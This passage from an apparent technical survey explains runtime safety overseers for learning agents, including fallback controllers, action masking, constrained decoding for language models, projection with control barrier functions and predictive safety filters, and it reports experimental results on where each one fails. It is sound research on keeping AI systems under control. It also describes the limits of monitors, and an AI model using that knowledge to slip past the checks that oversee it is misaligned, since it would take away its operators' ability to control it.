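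A stricter rule for returning control doesn't help much if the agent never changes. If the overseer in the braking example required two safe steps in a row, it would return control at 5 metres per second instead of 10, and the agent would use up the margin again. Phan and colleagues therefore retrain the agent while the fallback is in control. They simulate what the agent's proposals would have done and penalise the unrecoverable ones. In tests without the fallback from 1,000 starting points, the number of runs in which the agent proposed an unrecoverable action fell from 100 before retraining to 8 after, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) favours training the agent on the fallback's actions, because this doesn't require a simulation.

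Blending the two controllers' actions, as Cao and colleagues do, also avoids abrupt switches. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) applies this idea to Simplex. But a blend of two safe actions can be unsafe. If the agent steers left around a tree and the fallback steers right, the average steers straight into the tree.

### What the fallback costs the task

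A fallback ignores what the agent was trying to do. It brakes in the same way whether the agent wanted to overtake, turn off the road or park. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measure the resulting loss as "recovery regret":

RR = E[ 1_b(s) · ( V\*(s) − Q\*(s, b(s)) ) ]

Here 1_b(s) is 1 if the fallback takes over in state s and 0 if it doesn't. V\*(s) is the highest return possible from that state, and Q\*(s, b(s)) is the return if the fallback acts for one step and the best possible policy follows. The average is over the states the system visits, so regret is high if the fallback takes over often or if each takeover greatly reduces the return.

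In one simulated task, a robot had to reach a goal surrounded by two thick rotating walls, each with a small opening. Whenever the robot tried to go through the first opening in a way that failed the check, the fallback pushed it back outside. By the end of training, most agents still couldn't get past the first wall. In many of the tasks, the fallback took over more often as training went on, because the agents learned to head straight for the goal and kept running into the same obstacles.

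Banerjee and colleagues replaced the fixed fallback with a planner that looks five steps ahead. It searches for the actions with the highest expected return, but considers only paths on which the original fallback could still take over at every step. If it finds no such path, the original fallback acts. Across the tasks, this reduced the number of overrides by 76%. In the version of the two-wall task where the robot could accelerate in any direction, the average return rose from −0.9 to 13.0. With a single wall, the same robot's return was 11.6 under either method, so the planner helps mainly when the fixed fallback blocks the robot's progress.

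The agents also learned from the planner's actions, so only part of the improvement came from better replacement actions. Planning took 0.4 seconds per step in unoptimised code, which would use up most of a half-second step in the braking example. A fixed fallback isn't always bad for training. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) compared four designs and found that switching to a fallback at the edge of a precomputed safe set was best for learning.

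The check can also be too strict. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes a car driving in a clear lane, with another car in the next lane and an empty lane beyond that. The fallback is to move to the empty lane. Bastani's check fails if the other car is in the way, so the overseer starts the lane change even though driving straight on would have been safe.

A method called gatekeeper reduces this problem by considering later switches. It looks for the longest time that the agent could keep control before a safe switch to the fallback, and overrides only if there is no such time. Kim and colleagues compared the two methods in simulation, with five trials per task:

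| Task | Method | Steps left to the agent | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Bastani's check | 67.5% | yes |
| Highway | gatekeeper | 100% | yes |
| Hallway with a moving obstacle | Bastani's check | 55.3% | no |
| Hallway with a moving obstacle | gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes |

In the hallway, the robot could avoid the obstacle by moving into a side pocket. Under Bastani's check, it went back to the pocket every time the obstacle approached and never reached the end of the hallway.

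Both methods used the same fallback and agent, so the difference comes from the check. However, gatekeeper has to predict what the agent will do for several seconds, while Bastani's check needs only the agent's next action. Predicting several seconds of behavior is possible for a fixed controller, but much harder for a human driver or a language model.

### When there is no safe fallback

This design assumes that a safe fallback exists and that the designer has found it. For many robots, stopping is enough. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest circling in a clear area. For a spacecraft, they suggest a safe orbit.

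Stopping can be dangerous even where it is possible. A car that stops in a motorway lane avoids the obstacle ahead but may be hit from behind. Stopping a program while it is moving records from one database to another can leave some records in each and neither database usable, so halting a language model agent is not always safe. In both cases, a check that stopping is safe would pass if it covered only the danger the designer had in mind.

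Phan and colleagues tested their design on a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. Too much insulin makes blood sugar dangerously low. The fallback is to turn off the pump, but this can't remove insulin already given, so the overseer has to reject an excessive dose before the patient receives it. The check covers only low blood sugar, so leaving the pump off would pass even if the patient's blood sugar rose too high.

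A fallback may also be safe in most situations but not all. The F-16 system never starts its recovery manoeuvre during landing or aerial refuelling. Its designers ranked "do no harm" as the first requirement, followed by "do not interfere" and then "prevent collisions". Hobbs and colleagues say this ranking was critical to the system's acceptance.

In some designs, the fallback only has to work from the current state. Mehmood (2021) describes a version of Simplex that relies on stored sequences of commands, much like the stored plans of Park and colleagues. The stored plan must still end somewhere safe.

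### A person as the fallback

Many systems hand control to a person when the overseer rejects an action. A person can understand what the agent was trying to do and find a solution that a fixed controller lacks. But people take time to respond, and the system keeps moving in the meantime.

Suppose the driver in the braking example needs two seconds to take over, and the car keeps its speed until then. The car would travel 10 metres during the agent's next step, 40 metres while the driver reacts and 40 metres while braking. The overseer would therefore have to alert the driver when the obstacle was still 90 metres away, whereas automatic braking can wait until 50 metres. The example starts at 45 metres, which is far too late to alert the driver. In general, a delay of τ seconds adds vτ metres to the distance that the check requires.

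Earlier alerts also mean more false alarms. In some cases the agent would have braked by itself between 90 and 50 metres, and the driver would have taken over unnecessarily. False alarms make people trust a system less. While the F-16 system was in development, one pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary manoeuvre would probably lead pilots to turn it off, according to Hobbs and colleagues. To avoid this, the system's designers measured when pilots would pull up. They then set the system to act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained, which would be too late for a system that had to wait for a person to respond.

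The F-16 rescue shows how little time a human overseer may have. An instructor in another aircraft saw the dive and told the student three times to recover, as the student's aircraft passed 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. It was falling roughly 900 feet per second, so the calls spanned about four seconds. The student couldn't respond, and the automatic system took over at about the time of the third call.

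A designer can have an automatic fallback keep the system safe until a person is ready to decide what happens next. This works only if the system can wait safely and requests for a person's decision are rare enough to avoid the inattention that Anthropic reports in people who approve commands all day.

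## Masking unsafe actions before the choice is made

Masking removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses, so the agent still picks its own action from the safe ones. A fallback policy takes over after the agent has chosen an unsafe action.

### The masked policy

When the agent chooses from a list of actions, the overseer checks each one in the current state. Let φ(s, a) be 1 if the check verifies action a as safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. Krasowski and colleagues write the masked policy as

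π_m(a | s) = φ(s, a) π(a | s) / Σ_b φ(s, b) π(b | s)

This is the conditioned policy from the lane example, which has the smallest possible divergence from the agent's own policy at a single step.

In a neural network, masking takes about one line of code. The network gives each action a score called a logit, written l, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

π(a | s) = exp(l_a) / Σ_b exp(l_b)

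The overseer sets the logit of every unsafe action to minus infinity. Since exp(−∞) is 0, those actions get zero probability, and the softmax rescales the other probabilities to sum to 1.

Programmers often set the logits of unsafe actions to a large negative number, such as −100,000,000, instead of minus infinity. This works as long as at least one action is safe. If none is, all the logits are equal, and the softmax gives every unsafe action the same probability. A masked agent therefore needs either a proof that a safe action always exists or a fallback for when there is none.

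### Learning with a mask

Many learning algorithms follow the policy gradient, raising the log-probability of each chosen action in proportion to the return that came after it. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, prove that this still works when a mask changes the probabilities from outside the network. In any given state, the mask either leaves a logit alone or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. The masked policy, which is the one the agent follows, is therefore an ordinary policy with its own gradient.

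Their example has four actions with equal logits and a return of 1. If the agent picks the first action without a mask, the gradient for the four logits is (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25), so the update raises the first logit and lowers the others. If the overseer masks the third action, the other three each have a probability of one third, and the gradient for the same choice is (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33), so the masked action's logit doesn't change.

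The update should use the masked probabilities too. Huang and Ontañón also tested a version that picked actions with the mask but computed the update without it. Its final returns were similar or better, but the policy changed far more from one update to the next. On the largest map they tested, this version needed 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for correct masking.

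Q-learning algorithms estimate the action values Q(s, a) instead of adjusting a policy directly. After each step, they move Q(s, a) towards a target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. With a mask, the maximum covers only the safe actions in that state:

target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′), over safe actions a′ only

For example, the next state might have two safe actions with estimated values of 3 and 5, and an unsafe one with an estimate of 9. The agent can never try the unsafe action, so the 9 is a guess that experience will never correct. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the masked target is 5.5. Without the mask, the target would be 9.1, and the agent would head for that state to collect a reward it can't get. Off-policy algorithms reuse old experience, so they have to store the next state's mask with each step or recompute it.

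Masking also settles whether the agent should learn from the proposed action or the executed one, since the two never differ.

### Masks compared with penalties

A simpler way to discourage bad actions is to let the agent try them and subtract some reward each time. Huang and Ontañón compared this with masking in µRTS, a small strategy game in which the agent had to gather resources. The forbidden actions break the rules of the game rather than cause harm, but the mathematics is the same. On the largest map, only about 2 of the 576 squares hold a unit the agent can command, so a randomly chosen square is valid 0.3% of the time.

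| Map | Return with a mask | Best return with a penalty | Return after removing the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 40 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

The masked agents earned their first reward within 0.1% of the training time on every map, while the penalised agents needed between 0.4% and 3.4%. A penalty of 0.01 worked on the smallest map, but a penalty of 1 led to a return of zero even there. Most of the penalised agents learned to avoid invalid actions without learning to gather resources.

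Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, found another reason agents struggle without a mask. In Craftax, a game with 43 actions, "descend" works only on a staircase. Anywhere else it wastes a turn, so training makes it less likely. But the network uses the same parameters for every state, so the action also becomes less likely on staircases the agent hasn't reached yet. Without a mask, the probability of descending on a staircase fell from 2.3% to less than 0.01% within 50 million frames of play. Masking prevents this because it leaves the logits of forbidden actions unchanged.

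These agents eventually recovered, and by the end of training the best unmasked agent had an average return of 43.9, close to the masked agent's 45.6. So in Craftax masking mainly saved training time, whereas in µRTS the penalised agents hadn't learned the task on the larger maps when training ended.

### What a masked agent never learns

The zero in the gradient example also shows the main weakness of masking, which is that the agent gets no information about an action in the states where the overseer forbids it. The action's logit in those states depends on whatever the network learned about it in states where it was allowed and perhaps useful. If masking leaves only poor options in a state, the agent can learn that the state is worth less than others, but it doesn't learn which actions were unsafe or why.

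Removing the mask in µRTS cut returns by more than half on the two larger maps. On the largest one, the agent tried about 150 times, in a game of at most 200 steps, to command a unit that wasn't there. The game discards such commands, so the agent could still gather some resources.

The effect was much larger in Craftax, where removing the mask lowered the best masked agent's return from 45.6 to −0.9. Zabounidis and colleagues compared the network's representations of states where an action was allowed with those where it wasn't. In the masked agent, the correlation between the two was about 0.8 or higher, so the network barely distinguished them. It had never needed to tell these states apart because the overseer always did that for it.

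Their remedy is to train the network to predict the mask as well as choose actions. When the agent used its predicted mask in place of the real one, its return was 43.2. With the real mask, its return was 48.8, slightly better than the ordinary masked agent's. The predictions were about 99% accurate, which is good enough for a game but doesn't guarantee safety. Even this agent learns only which actions the overseer forbids, because a yes-or-no label doesn't include a reason.

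### Knowing the whole safe set

The main drawback of masking is that the overseer has to know the whole set of safe actions. If each check simulates 20 steps, checking all 43 actions takes 860 simulated steps every time the agent acts, compared with 20 for checking one proposed action.

An overseer can save time by verifying only a few actions, but Krasowski and colleagues warn that an agent with so few options can't explore enough to learn well. Masking therefore needs a check that is fast but not too strict.

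The number of actions can also be enormous. A command in µRTS has eight parts, such as which unit to move and in which direction, so there are about 3 billion combinations on the largest map. Huang and Ontañón's network chooses each part separately, so it needs only 1,188 logits. They masked only two of the eight parts, so the agent could still pick invalid values for the others. Masking parts separately also can't rule out a bad combination without ruling out some good ones.

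In some applications, computing the mask is the slowest step. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, give the example of designing a building. Each action changes the design, and checking the new design against the requirements may take extensive simulation. They propose learning the mask by trying actions. In their model, an invalid action ends the attempt, and each try reveals an exact score that is positive for valid actions and negative for invalid ones. If the score is a weighted sum of d known features, each informative try removes one unknown, so a sensible agent makes at most d mistakes.

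The timing of those mistakes also matters. In one example from Reboul and colleagues, the agent has to find the door with the highest reward. Choosing an invalid door at the start forfeits the whole attempt, but some doors lead to a long corridor that gives almost as much reward and lets the agent test the same doors at the end, risking only the last reward. An optimistic algorithm never uses the corridor, because it assumes that every untried door might be the best one. Reboul and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm that plans where to test. Learning a mask this way makes sense for a design program, where a mistake wastes computing time, but not for a car on a public road.

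### Masks for continuous actions

A braking level can be any number between 0 and 1, so the overseer can't check every option one by one. Krasowski and colleagues instead rescale the full range of actions so that it fits inside the safe range. If A is the full range and A_s the safe one, the executed action is

ã = min(A_s) + (a − min(A)) · (max(A_s) − min(A_s)) / (max(A) − min(A))

For the car 10 metres from the wall, where safe braking levels run from 0.47 to 1, this gives ã = 0.47 + 0.53a. An output of 0 becomes braking at 0.47, and an output of 0.6 becomes braking at 0.79.

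Rescaling changes safe proposals as well as unsafe ones, so it isn't a least-restrictive filter. An agent that trains with the rescaling can adapt, because its output then specifies a position within the safe range. But if an agent learned to brake without it, adding the rescaling would produce a harder stop than the agent's output specified.

When an action has several parts, the formula applies to each part separately, so the safe set has to be a box. Krasowski and colleagues also require it to have the same centre as the full range. Many safe sets have other shapes. A simple drone with two rotors rises according to the sum of their thrusts and turns according to the difference, so whether one thrust is safe depends on the other. Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, found that they often couldn't compute a suitable box for such a drone at all. They developed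 three masks for more general shapes:

- The ray mask moves an action along a straight line towards the centre c of the safe set. It executes c + (λ_s/λ)(a − c), where λ_s is the distance from the centre to the edge of the safe set in that direction, and λ is the distance to the edge of the full range.
- The generator mask describes the safe set as a stretched and flattened cube, called a zonotope. The agent picks a point a in the cube, and the matrix G converts it into a safe action, c + Ga.
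- The distributional mask cuts off the part of the agent's probability distribution that lies outside the safe set and scales up the rest, just as masking does for a list of actions.

In the car example, they treat the same outputs quite differently:

| Agent's output | Rescaling | Ray mask | Distributional mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 | never drawn |
| 0.6 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
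| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ray mask doesn't affect the policy gradient, because the way it moves an action doesn't depend on the network's parameters. The distributional mask adds a term for the total probability of the safe set, which changes as the policy learns. When actions are discrete, the softmax accounts for this term. When they are continuous, Stolz and colleagues couldn't compute the term's gradient and treated it as zero, which they think may explain why this mask learned slightly more slowly.

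They compared the masks with an overseer that replaced each forbidden action with a random allowed one, and with an agent that had no overseer. In one task, the agent had to reach a goal behind an obstacle. In another, the attempt ended if a simulated walking robot exceeded a limit on its total power.

| Method | Return, obstacle task | Return, walking task | Computing time, walking task |
|---|---|---|---|
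| No overseer | −71 | 1 | 1× |
| Random replacement | −60 | 235 | 2.5× |
| Ray mask | −20 | 1,942 | 2.7× |
| Generator mask | 19 | 1,444 | 1.6× |
| Distributional mask | −14 | not tested | about 170× |

Random replacement and the masks allow the same actions, so the differences in their results come from how the action is chosen. In two drone tasks, the masks did about as well as random replacement. The ray mask's lead in the walking task is also uncertain, because returns varied widely between training runs.

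All three masks need a convex safe set, meaning that a straight line between any two safe actions contains only safe actions. A car that can safely pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but not drive straight at it, has two separate safe ranges, and none of these masks can include both.

### How step-by-step masks distort whole sequences

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is an action, and the text so far is the state. If the output must follow strict rules, such as the grammar of a programming language, a program can mask every token that would break them. This is called constrained decoding, and companies such as OpenAI offer it in their products.

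Each mask makes the smallest possible change at its own step, but together they can change the whole output far more than necessary. Suppose a model writes two tokens, starting with A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. Its second token is valid only 1% of the time after A, but 50% of the time after B. The mask allows both A and B because either can lead to a valid output, so 90% of outputs still start with A. The mask then forces the second token to be valid.

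The result is very different if the model writes complete outputs and a program keeps only the valid ones. The model writes a valid output starting with A with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and one starting with B with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Only 0.009/0.059, or about 15%, of the valid outputs start with A. This method diverges from the model's own distribution by 2.83 nats, compared with 4.21 for step-by-step masking.

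Masking and resampling gave the same probabilities for a single choice. For a sequence, they match only if the agent resamples one token at a time. Resampling the whole output gives the 15%.

*AdapTrack* (2025) gives a general formula for the distortion. At each step, masking divides the probability of the output by the share of probability the mask allowed. Outputs starting with A become 100 times as likely as before, and those starting with B only twice as likely. Masking therefore gives the largest boost to outputs whose beginnings the model would rarely have continued correctly.

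In 2024, Kanghee Park and colleagues described how to correct this, in work on what they called grammar-aligned decoding. The correct probability of a token is proportional to the model's own probability multiplied by c, the chance that the model would go on to finish with a valid output:

P(token | text so far, valid output) ∝ p(token | text so far) · c(text so far + token)

In the example, c is 0.01 for A and 0.5 for B. An ordinary mask treats c as 1 whenever a valid ending exists, however unlikely. Calculating c exactly requires summing over every possible continuation, which *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) notes is infeasible.

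### Correcting the distortion

Redrawing the whole output until it is valid gives the right probabilities, but it can take a very long time. Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, asked a model to write test files for a database program, and only 2 of 500 were valid.

Park's group proposed ASAp, which starts by assuming that every continuation is valid and lowers its estimates of c as it finds errors. It eventually reaches the correct distribution, but this can take thousands of samples. According to *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024), ASAp is slow when many different errors are possible, because it has to discover each one. On the database task, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues found that 100 ASAp samples were further from the correct distribution than samples from ordinary masking.

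Their own method starts with a masked output and repeatedly rewrites part of it under the mask. It decides whether to keep each new version based on how likely the model was to write the old and new versions without the mask. In the two-token example, if it rewrites the whole output each time, it always accepts a change from A to B but accepts a change from B to A only 2% of the time. After ten steps, the share of outputs starting with A falls from 90% to about 37%. It would need many more steps to get close to 15%.

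*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) returns to redrawing the whole output. Its method, CARS, lets the model write freely. The checker then records every invalid token at each position along the way, and the next draw avoids them all. In the example, one draw starting with A shows that 99% of the continuations after A are invalid. The weight of A falls from 0.9 to 0.009, and the chance that the next draw is valid rises from 6% to 54%. The valid outputs still have exactly the right probabilities.

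They tested it on 1,034 questions that a model had to turn into database queries:

| Method | Correct answers | Outputs generated per question |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step masking | 52.5% | 1.00 |
| Redrawing the whole output | 57.6% | 2.06 |
| Ten-step rewriting | 56.9% | 10.00 |
| CARS | 57.8% | 1.11 |

Plain redrawing is as accurate as CARS, so the improvement over masking comes from the correct probabilities, and CARS's memory only saves work. When Parys and colleagues generated files to test an XML parser, the files from CARS exercised about 7,985 lines of the parser's code, compared with 7,115 for masking. But CARS works poorly when errors appear late in the text or the model rarely writes anything valid. On one database task, it produced fewer than 100 valid files in 2,000 attempts.

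Another approach generates several outputs in parallel, regularly copying the ones that still look likely under the correct distribution and dropping the others. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) improves the mask used in this approach. An ordinary mask can let a model keep opening brackets until it no longer has space to close them. The improved mask allows a token only if a valid ending still fits in the remaining space. With 16 parallel outputs, this raised the share of valid tool calls in one format from 95.4% to 100%, and generation was 10% slower than with no mask, compared with 8% slower for the ordinary mask.

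That mask still ignores how likely a valid ending is. Dang and colleagues therefore add a small model that estimates this, which makes generation 3 to 10 times slower. On database queries with four parallel outputs, accuracy was 65.4% with the ordinary mask, 66.8% with the improved mask and 67.9% with the small model. With a single output, the ordinary mask did best. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) proposes a method that needs less compute, which estimates the correction from the state of the program that checks the grammar, using 1,000 unconstrained outputs as training data.

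All these corrections are meant to reproduce what the model would have written anyway, which helps only if the model already tends to favor good outputs. The model can instead be trained with the mask in place, as reinforcement learning agents are, so that it learns which beginnings lead to good valid outputs. *GrammarRL* (2026) takes this approach. On one benchmark, its model scored about 0.55 with a single output. Always choosing the most likely allowed token without this training scored 0.34, and the most elaborate sampling correction, which generated ten outputs, scored 0.24.

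## Projecting an unsafe action onto the nearest safe one

Projection executes the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed. It suits numerical actions, such as braking levels or motor speeds, because similar numbers usually have similar effects.

### Solving for the nearest action

The overseer has to solve an optimisation problem. Among all the actions x that are safe in the current state, it must find the one with the smallest distance ‖x − a‖ from the proposed action a. In the simplest case, safety only requires a weighted sum of the action's components to stay within a limit, g · x ≤ b. A proposal that meets the limit runs unchanged. Otherwise the excess is g · a − b, and the shortest way to remove it is to move directly against g:

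ã = a − max(0, (g · a − b) / (g · g)) · g

For example, two motors share a 6-kilowatt supply. The first draws 1 kilowatt per unit of speed and the second draws 2, so g = (1, 2) and b = 6. The agent proposes speeds of (3, 4), which would draw 11 kilowatts. The excess is 5 and g · g is also 5, so the overseer subtracts g once and runs the motors at (2, 2). The second motor slows more because slowing it saves more power per unit of speed. The overseer would also change proposals of (4, 6) and (5, 8) to (2, 2). This effect, called action aliasing, can hinder the agent's learning.

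With several linear limits, the problem becomes a quadratic program, which here minimises a squared distance within those limits. Standard software solves these programs quickly. But a single program, like the masks for continuous actions, can't handle two separate safe ranges, such as left and right of an obstacle. The overseer would have to solve one program for each side and compare the results. If the agent steers almost straight at the obstacle, a tiny change in its proposal can switch the car from one side to the other.

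### A safety layer learned from data

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, used this formula for agents whose designers have records of a system's behaviour but no model of it. They trained a small neural network to predict how the action would change a safety measurement, such as a temperature, one step later. The prediction is linear in the action:

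next measurement ≈ current measurement + g(s) · a

If a data centre is at 24 degrees with a limit of 25, and the network predicts that each unit of the action adds half a degree, a proposed action of 4 would bring the temperature to 26, so the safety layer reduces the action to 2.

For each task, the training data came from 1,000 episodes of random actions. Repeating one random action throughout each episode gave more accurate predictions but a worse safety layer, so having varied data mattered more than predicting that data accurately.

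Dalal and colleagues tested the safety layer in four simulated tasks where an agent had to move a ball or a spaceship to a target without touching the walls. With the layer, no agent touched a wall during training in any of the ten runs per task. When the researchers instead subtracted reward near the walls, many episodes ended in a collision, wherever they set the penalty to begin.

The layer predicts only one step ahead, so it can't detect that a spaceship is already moving too fast to stop. Dalal and colleagues compensated with a safety margin. In the ball tasks, the walls were at 0 and 1, but the layer started correcting at 0.1 and 0.9. The formula also assumes that only one limit matters at a time. That assumption caused no problems near corners in their tests, but a system with many interacting limits would need a full quadratic program.

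### Control barrier functions

Control theory offers a more principled way to slow a system down before it reaches a limit. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe a function h(s) that is zero or positive in safe states and negative elsewhere. In the 1940s, Nagumo proved that a system stays in the safe set if h never decreases at the boundary, where h = 0. A filter that enforced only this rule would do nothing until the last moment. The barrier method therefore sets a condition throughout the safe set:

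rate of change of h ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive rate constant, though the general theory also allows other increasing functions of h. h can fall quickly when it is large but must fall more slowly as it approaches zero. If the condition always holds, h after t seconds is at least its starting value times e^(−αt), which never reaches zero.

In many machines, the action affects the motion linearly. The rate of change of h is then p + q · a, where p is the rate when the action is zero and q is the effect of each component of the action. The barrier condition becomes −q · a ≤ p + αh, which is a linear limit with g = −q and b = p + αh. The overseer can therefore use the formula above, or a quadratic program if there are several barriers. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) gives conditions under which the solution varies continuously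 with the state.

Suppose a robot is at position 8 on a track with a limit at 10, and its action is its velocity v. The barrier function h is the remaining gap, which is 2. The gap shrinks at rate v, so the condition is v ≤ αh. With α = 0.5, the highest velocity allowed is 1, so the projection reduces a proposed velocity of 3 to 1. If the agent keeps proposing 3, the gap shrinks to 0.74 after two seconds and 0.27 after four, but never closes. If a disturbance pushes the robot to 10.4, the highest velocity allowed is −0.2, so the robot has to move back.

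The rate constant determines when the filter starts slowing this agent down. With α = 0.5, it starts at position 4, and with α = 2, it starts at position 8.5. A robot that can stop instantly could safely move at speed 3 at both positions, so a barrier filter overrides some safe proposals and isn't least-restrictive in the sense of Oh and colleagues. In return, its corrections start small and grow gradually.

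For a car, the distance d to an obstacle doesn't work as a barrier function, because braking changes the speed first and the distance only later. Ames and colleagues instead choose an evasive manoeuvre, such as full braking, and define h as the smallest distance to the obstacle during that manoeuvre. For the car in the earlier braking example, which can brake at 5 metres per second squared, this gives h = d − v²/10. The manoeuvre always meets the barrier condition, so at least one action is always available. It serves as a fallback policy built into the barrier function, but the overseer executes the acceptable action nearest to the AI's proposed one rather than the fallback's.

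### The braking car with projection

In that example, the car starts at 20 metres per second, 45 metres from the obstacle, and the agent always proposes to keep its speed. The overseer makes the same check every half second, but now applies the gentlest braking that passes it.

The car starts with a margin of 5 metres. If it brakes at b for half a second, it has 35 + 0.125b metres left and a speed of 20 − 0.5b. The next state is recoverable if

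35 + 0.125b ≥ (20 − 0.5b)² / 10

The smallest b that satisfies this is about 2.4. The first override therefore brakes less than half as hard as the fallback, but it uses up the entire margin. From then on, only full braking is safe, so the car brakes fully until it stops in the ninth step.

| Method | First override (m/s²) | Largest override (m/s²) | Steps overridden | Speed removed (m/s) | Squared change, summed over time |
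|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 5 | 5 | 8 of 9 | 20 | 100 |
| Projection | 2.4 | 5 | 9 of 9 | 20 | 97 |
| Steady braking | 4.4 | 4.4 | 9 of 9 | 20 | 89 |

Projection and the fallback brake by the same total amount over the whole stop, because the car has to lose 20 metres per second either way, but projection overrides one more step. Steady braking from the start would have made the first override larger than under projection but the largest one smaller, and it has the lowest sum of squared overrides of the three. Making the smallest change at each step therefore does not necessarily make the smallest change over the whole trajectory.

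A barrier filter with h = d − v²/10 and α = 0.5 comes close to steady braking. If it can adjust the brakes continuously, it starts at 4.4 metres per second squared and never goes above 4.6, because it uses up the margin gradually. However, it would normally have begun to slow the car 80 metres from the obstacle, whereas the fallback can start as late as 50 metres away.

### Planning several steps ahead

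Instead of working out a barrier function in advance, an overseer can search for a safe plan at every step. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, call this a predictive safety filter. It chooses a sequence of N actions whose first action is as close as possible to the agent's proposal, subject to three conditions:

- Each predicted state follows from the one before according to the model.
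- All the states and actions stay within their limits.
- The last state is in a terminal set, where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely.

The overseer executes only the first action and plans again at the next step. If it can't find a new N-step plan, it looks for one with N − 1 steps. One must exist if the model is right, because the rest of the previous plan still leads to the terminal set. The overseer keeps shortening the plan until it can find a full-length one again or the system reaches the terminal set.

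Bastani's check from the fallback section is similar, but it tests only one fixed manoeuvre. A predictive filter can find any safe route within its horizon, so it allows more proposals, but it has to solve a larger problem at every step.

To allow for errors in the model, Wabersich and Zeilinger make the limits stricter for later steps of the plan. They tested this on a simulated pendulum that had to swing up to 180 degrees without passing 185. With their settings, the limits shrink by 2% after one step and by about 38% after twenty. The agent learned the task in eight attempts, or 30 seconds of movement, without breaking the limit. The filter intervened less often as the model improved. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) extends the approach to neural networks that predict the system's movements.

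Although this filter plans many steps ahead, it tries to keep only the first action close to the agent's, so it can have the same problem as projection in the braking example. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, observed this problem on a small drone. Its controller tried to follow a path that swung 1.5 metres to each side, but the filter had to keep the drone within 0.75 metres. Each time the filter pushed the drone back from the limit, the controller's next command was safe again, so the drone returned to the limit and had to be pushed back again, the same chatter that affects fallback designs.

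The modified objective counts the corrections over the next M steps, giving later ones less weight. The filter simulates the controller to predict what it will propose. The table shows averages over five flights of 497 steps each.

| Steps counted | Number of corrections | Overall size of corrections | Largest correction | Jerkiness of the commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | 2.96 | 0.46 | 30.3 |
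| 2 | 81 | 2.89 | 0.45 | 23.2 |
| 5 | 175 | 2.51 | 0.42 | 13.7 |
| 10 | 194 | 2.03 | 0.30 | 6.2 |

Counting ten steps reduced the overall size of the corrections by 31% and cut the drone's oscillation near the limit from 16.3 to 3.6 centimetres. It also made corrections more than twice as frequent, because the filter acted earlier. A designer who chose the filter with the lowest override rate would therefore get the most oscillation.

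In simulation, counting ten steps took 60% more computing time than counting one. The method also requires a controller that the filter can simulate, so it doesn't suit a human pilot. A simpler remedy is to penalise any sudden change in the commands, but a filter that did this made 299 corrections per flight. It also interferes with rapid movements that are safe.

### Getting stuck at the boundary

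A projected action can keep a system safe but stop it from ever finishing its task. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) gives the example of a robot that must reach the point (0, 0) while avoiding a round obstacle of radius 1.5 centred at (0, 3).

When the robot is at the top of the obstacle, at (0, 4.5), the goal is straight below it. The safe velocities are those that don't point into the obstacle, so projection removes the downward part of the proposed velocity. This leaves a velocity of zero, so the robot stops.

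Whether this matters in practice depends on what happens nearby. If the agent always heads straight for the goal, a small push to either side lets the robot slide around the obstacle. But suppose the agent corrects sideways errors six times as strongly as vertical ones, as in the example from Reis and colleagues. When the robot is slightly to the right of the top, the agent then proposes a velocity that is mostly down and partly to the left. Projection removes the part that points into the obstacle, and the rest takes the robot back to the top. By this calculation, the robot gets stuck if it starts anywhere on the obstacle's edge within about 66 degrees of the top.

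Reis and colleagues studied a quadratic program that treats safety as a strict requirement and relaxes the requirement to make progress towards the goal when the two conflict. Even a robot that started well away from the obstacle, at (4, 4), failed to reach the goal. They added a constraint that rotates the function measuring progress as the robot nears the obstacle, so that the pull towards the goal and the push away from the obstacle never line up exactly. Every simulated path then reached the goal. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) locates all the possible resting points for more general systems and proposes a different modification of the program.

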